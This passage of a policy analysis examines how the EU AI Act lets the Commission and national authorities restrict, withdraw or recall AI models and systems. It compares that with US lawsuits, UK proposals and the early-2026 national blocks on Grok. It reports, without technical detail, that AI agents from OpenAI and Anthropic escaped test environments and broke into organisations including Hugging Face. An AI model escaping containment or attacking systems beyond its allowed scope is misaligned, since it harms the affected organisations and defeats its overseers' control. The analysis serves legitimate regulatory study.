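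Oddly, the second kind of measure has a stricter written condition than the third. The Commission may ask for a recall "where necessary and appropriate", and the text doesn't require an evaluation first. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a milder one might have been enough. The first kind doesn't cover the duties in Article 55 to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. If a developer neglected those duties, the Commission would have to fine it or use one of the other two kinds.

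Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer can be fined for ignoring one. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access or failing to carry out a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

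A fine of this size may not always be enough to make a developer withdraw a model. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €30 billion, of which €3 billion comes from selling one model in the EU. The maximum fine is €900 million, while withdrawing the model for four months would cost €1 billion in sales. A developer that compared only these two sums would keep selling. But withdrawing the model would also save some costs, and refusing would risk further fines and damage to its reputation.

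According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general product rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

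A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The Commission can reopen the matter if the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

### Urgent measures

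All of this could take months, so the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only when a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects makes the case urgent. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight indicates an infringement. The regulation sets no maximum length for these measures, which are the closest EU equivalent to California's immediate suspension of a robotaxi permit.

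The Commission's power to order interim measures may be open to legal challenge. It appears in a regulation that the Commission itself adopted, under provisions of the AI Act that let it set the "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures. A developer could argue that blocking a model is a new power rather than a procedural detail, and that only the EU's legislators could create it. The Commission could reply that its other powers would be useless if the damage were done before it could use them. No court has decided the question, so a developer might challenge the first interim order just when the Commission most needs to act quickly.

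### The separate route for AI systems

The Act distinguishes a model from a system built with it. An airline's chatbot, for example, is one system, but the general-purpose model it runs on may also serve thousands of other companies. An authority that finds a fault in the chatbot can act on the chatbot without affecting the model.

Articles 79 to 82 govern this route. The recital quoted by Springlex applies it to high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that break the Act's transparency rules, if they present a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or sooner if other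 product law sets a shorter deadline.

Suppose an authority finds on 1 March 2028 that software for screening job applicants breaks the Act, and tells the provider the same day. The provider has until 22 March to fix it or take it off the market. If it does neither, the authority can ban the software in its own country and notify the others. The ban counts as justified across the EU if neither another country nor the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the Act itself prohibits that kind of system. If either objects, the Commission decides under Article 81. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk.

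The 15 days start only after the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline, so the procedure is slower than the 15 days suggest.

A system can also comply with every rule and still be dangerous. Hospital triage software might meet all the accuracy and documentation requirements while tired staff follow its rankings without checking them. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority require the provider to remove such a risk from every copy it has supplied in the EU. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. This power covers only high-risk systems, but it is valuable because an authority can act on evidence from actual use without having to find a broken rule.

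| | Model (Article 93) | Model, urgent measure | System that breaks the Act (Article 79) | High-risk system that complies (Article 82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | A risk and a breach of the Act | A risk despite compliance |
| Deadline for the company | The Commission sets it | The Commission sets it | 15 working days at most | The authority sets it |
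| Strongest measure | Recall | Keeping the model off the market | Recall | Whatever is needed to remove the risk |
| Check on the decision | The developer's right to respond, then the EU courts | The EU courts | Objections from other countries or the Commission | Review by the Commission |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, since July, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It would therefore supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise an airline chatbot that another company built on an OpenAI model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says that national authorities still supervise some systems whose provider made the underlying model, including those in regulated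 products such as medical devices and those that courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions use.

For now, the route for systems matters mostly for bans and transparency rules, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the Commission has done since August

On 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was already discussing the summer's incidents with both companies. This fits the approach in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

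| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson publicly mentions recall |
| October | News outlets report information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both may open in December or January |

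The August requests were a general check on the industry. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could give it evidence that no developer would volunteer.

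*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Most were companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

In September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall in connection with specific incidents. The statement was a warning and did not start a procedure.

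The Commission next requested information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said its requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

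The latest article, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), reports that unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg expect formal investigations, but a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission is therefore at the first of its three steps with both companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but this does not appear to have been a formal evaluation under Article 92.

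It is too early to call this slow. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer people for its task. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

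### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on the summer's incidents, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the arguments that Euronews collected. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a system put into service. He added that the law's drafters had never foreseen such escapes.

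An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Act does not cover the testing phase, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, since it operates worldwide and the breach affected customers in the EU. This may be why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents had hit any EU-based organisations. On this theory, whether the Act covers an escape could depend on whose server the agent reaches.

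Stanciuc reports a second argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument concerns what the developer did rather than where the agent went. It seems the better argument when the incident involved a model already on the market, because the developer must assess and reduce that model's risks anyway. It is weaker for a research model the company has never released.

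The dispute matters most for fines. Even if the break-ins themselves fall outside the Act, the AI Office can ask about models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU and evaluate them for systemic risks. It could treat the incidents as a reason to suspect that the released models would behave the same way. It probably could not make a company stop using an unreleased model internally, since there is nothing to withdraw from the market. Even if OpenAI had received a request before July to withdraw every model it sold, it could have kept running the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

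### Fines, lawsuits and proposed powers in the United States and Britain

American states have less power over a model than the Commission does. The California and New York laws on advanced AI provide for fines, but neither lets officials take a model off the market. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous to use has to either persuade the developer to withdraw it or find another law that allows its removal.

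The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can lead to an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction might bar a developer from running hacking tests until an outside expert has checked that the agents cannot reach the internet. That would change the developer's conduct far more directly than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, and it could cover internal testing, where the attack began.

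The drawback is that the state has to prove its case in court, unlike after a permit suspension. A trial can take years. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, after weighing how likely the state is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. OpenAI could argue that it has already improved its isolation and monitoring, so an order would prevent no further harm. The state would then need evidence about the current safeguards, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

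Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, in a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit". In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. The federal government can also block models quickly. Cornelißen cites US blocks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as a warning to European companies that a model can suddenly become unavailable.

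Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to act earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

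According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. The objection is partly right, because Anthropic can afford assessments and delays that might ruin a smaller rival. But it applies more to the cost of compliance than to the blocking power, which would mainly constrain Anthropic and its largest competitors. Limiting the whole law to the few developers with the most capable models would address much of the objection.

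Evidence is a harder problem, because the model does not yet exist when a government decides whether to block a training run, so there are no incident reports about it and nothing to monitor. Officials would have to rely on tests of earlier models and of partly trained versions, and on the developer's record of containing them. They could justify a block more easily by pointing to a known failure, such as a test environment that agents have escaped twice, than by predicting what the new model will be able to do.

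In Britain, the committee report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) also proposes a power to stop. Such a power would need a clear trigger and a rule on who must prove what while the stop lasts. California's driverless-car rules include both.

### The national blocks on Grok

Governments can restrict an AI product quickly under laws that have nothing to do with AI, as they did in January 2026 with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Around the new year, users of the social network X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses.

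Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed on 11 January, both using their powers over online content. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices demanding better safeguards. It found the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abusive images after Grok had made them.

Neither country needed a failure rate, because each image could break the law by itself. Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, so officials could see them without logs from the company. In the summer's break-ins, by contrast, most of the evidence was in the developers' own transcripts. This difference largely explains why two governments could act within about two weeks, while the Commission was still assessing written replies almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

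The blocks were also easy to reverse. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, once X had told the regulator that the new safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, following a letter from X that listed its measures. Indonesia made the restoration conditional and said it would keep checking and could block Grok again.

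The sequence suggests that the blocks put pressure on X, but regulators in Britain, the EU and elsewhere were also making demands in the same weeks, and X might have changed Grok without any block. The conditions for lifting the blocks were also fairly weak, since a company's letter describes what it intends its safeguards to do. A regulator could have asked testers to try several hundred times to produce such images, rewording their prompts in the ways users had found. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would be at most about 1%.

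The EU has since banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, and general systems that can easily be used for it and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent such material and correct "observed or reported misuse". User reports could therefore affect whether a system is legal. A provider that received 500 complaints about the same trick and left it working for a month would find it hard to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

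If the Grok case happened again in the EU, the AI Office would probably handle it, because Grok runs on xAI's own model and is part of a very large platform.

### Practical limits

Restrictions work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights are public. Authorities can ask websites to stop hosting the file and act against companies that build unsafe systems with it, but they first have to find those companies. For an open-weight model, the Commission's power to keep it off the market in an emergency is therefore more useful than its power to recall it, provided the Commission learns of the danger before release.

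A national or EU-wide restriction also leaves the model available elsewhere. Some users will reach it through a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. The restriction can still protect the public if most people don't bother to get around it, but it does little to stop a determined criminal.

Many users may depend on the model for harmless work. If a regulator withdrew the model behind a hospital's triage software overnight, patients might wait longer than they would have with the faulty system. Cornelißen advises companies to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and to rehearse the switch. A regulator can also limit the disruption by choosing a narrower measure, such as stopping sales to new customers or removing the model's internet access while leaving text answers available.

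When a regulator withdraws a model, users will often switch to a substitute, which may be safer or more dangerous. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 10 of every million conversations, and 80% of those conversations move to a rival after the model is withdrawn. Dangerous answers would fall from 10 to 4 if the rival's rate is 5 per million, but rise to 12 if its rate is 15. A regulator that has time should therefore test the likely substitutes before it withdraws a model. This argument does not apply to a danger that only one model poses, such as an unusual ability to break into other companies' systems.

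These difficulties help explain why the usual remedy is for the developer to act voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. A developer can probably act faster than any regulator because it has the evidence, controls the servers and knows which earlier version worked.

But a developer that withdraws a model voluntarily also decides when to bring it back, and it loses money every day until then. The EU's binding commitments can remove some of that discretion without slowing the withdrawal. The developer would roll the model back at once, then commit to conditions for its return, such as a set number of reruns of the incident by outside testers without a failure, and a monitor that catches a stated share of planted cases. If it restored the model without meeting them, the Commission could reopen the case and cite the breach, which is much easier to prove than a systemic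 risk.
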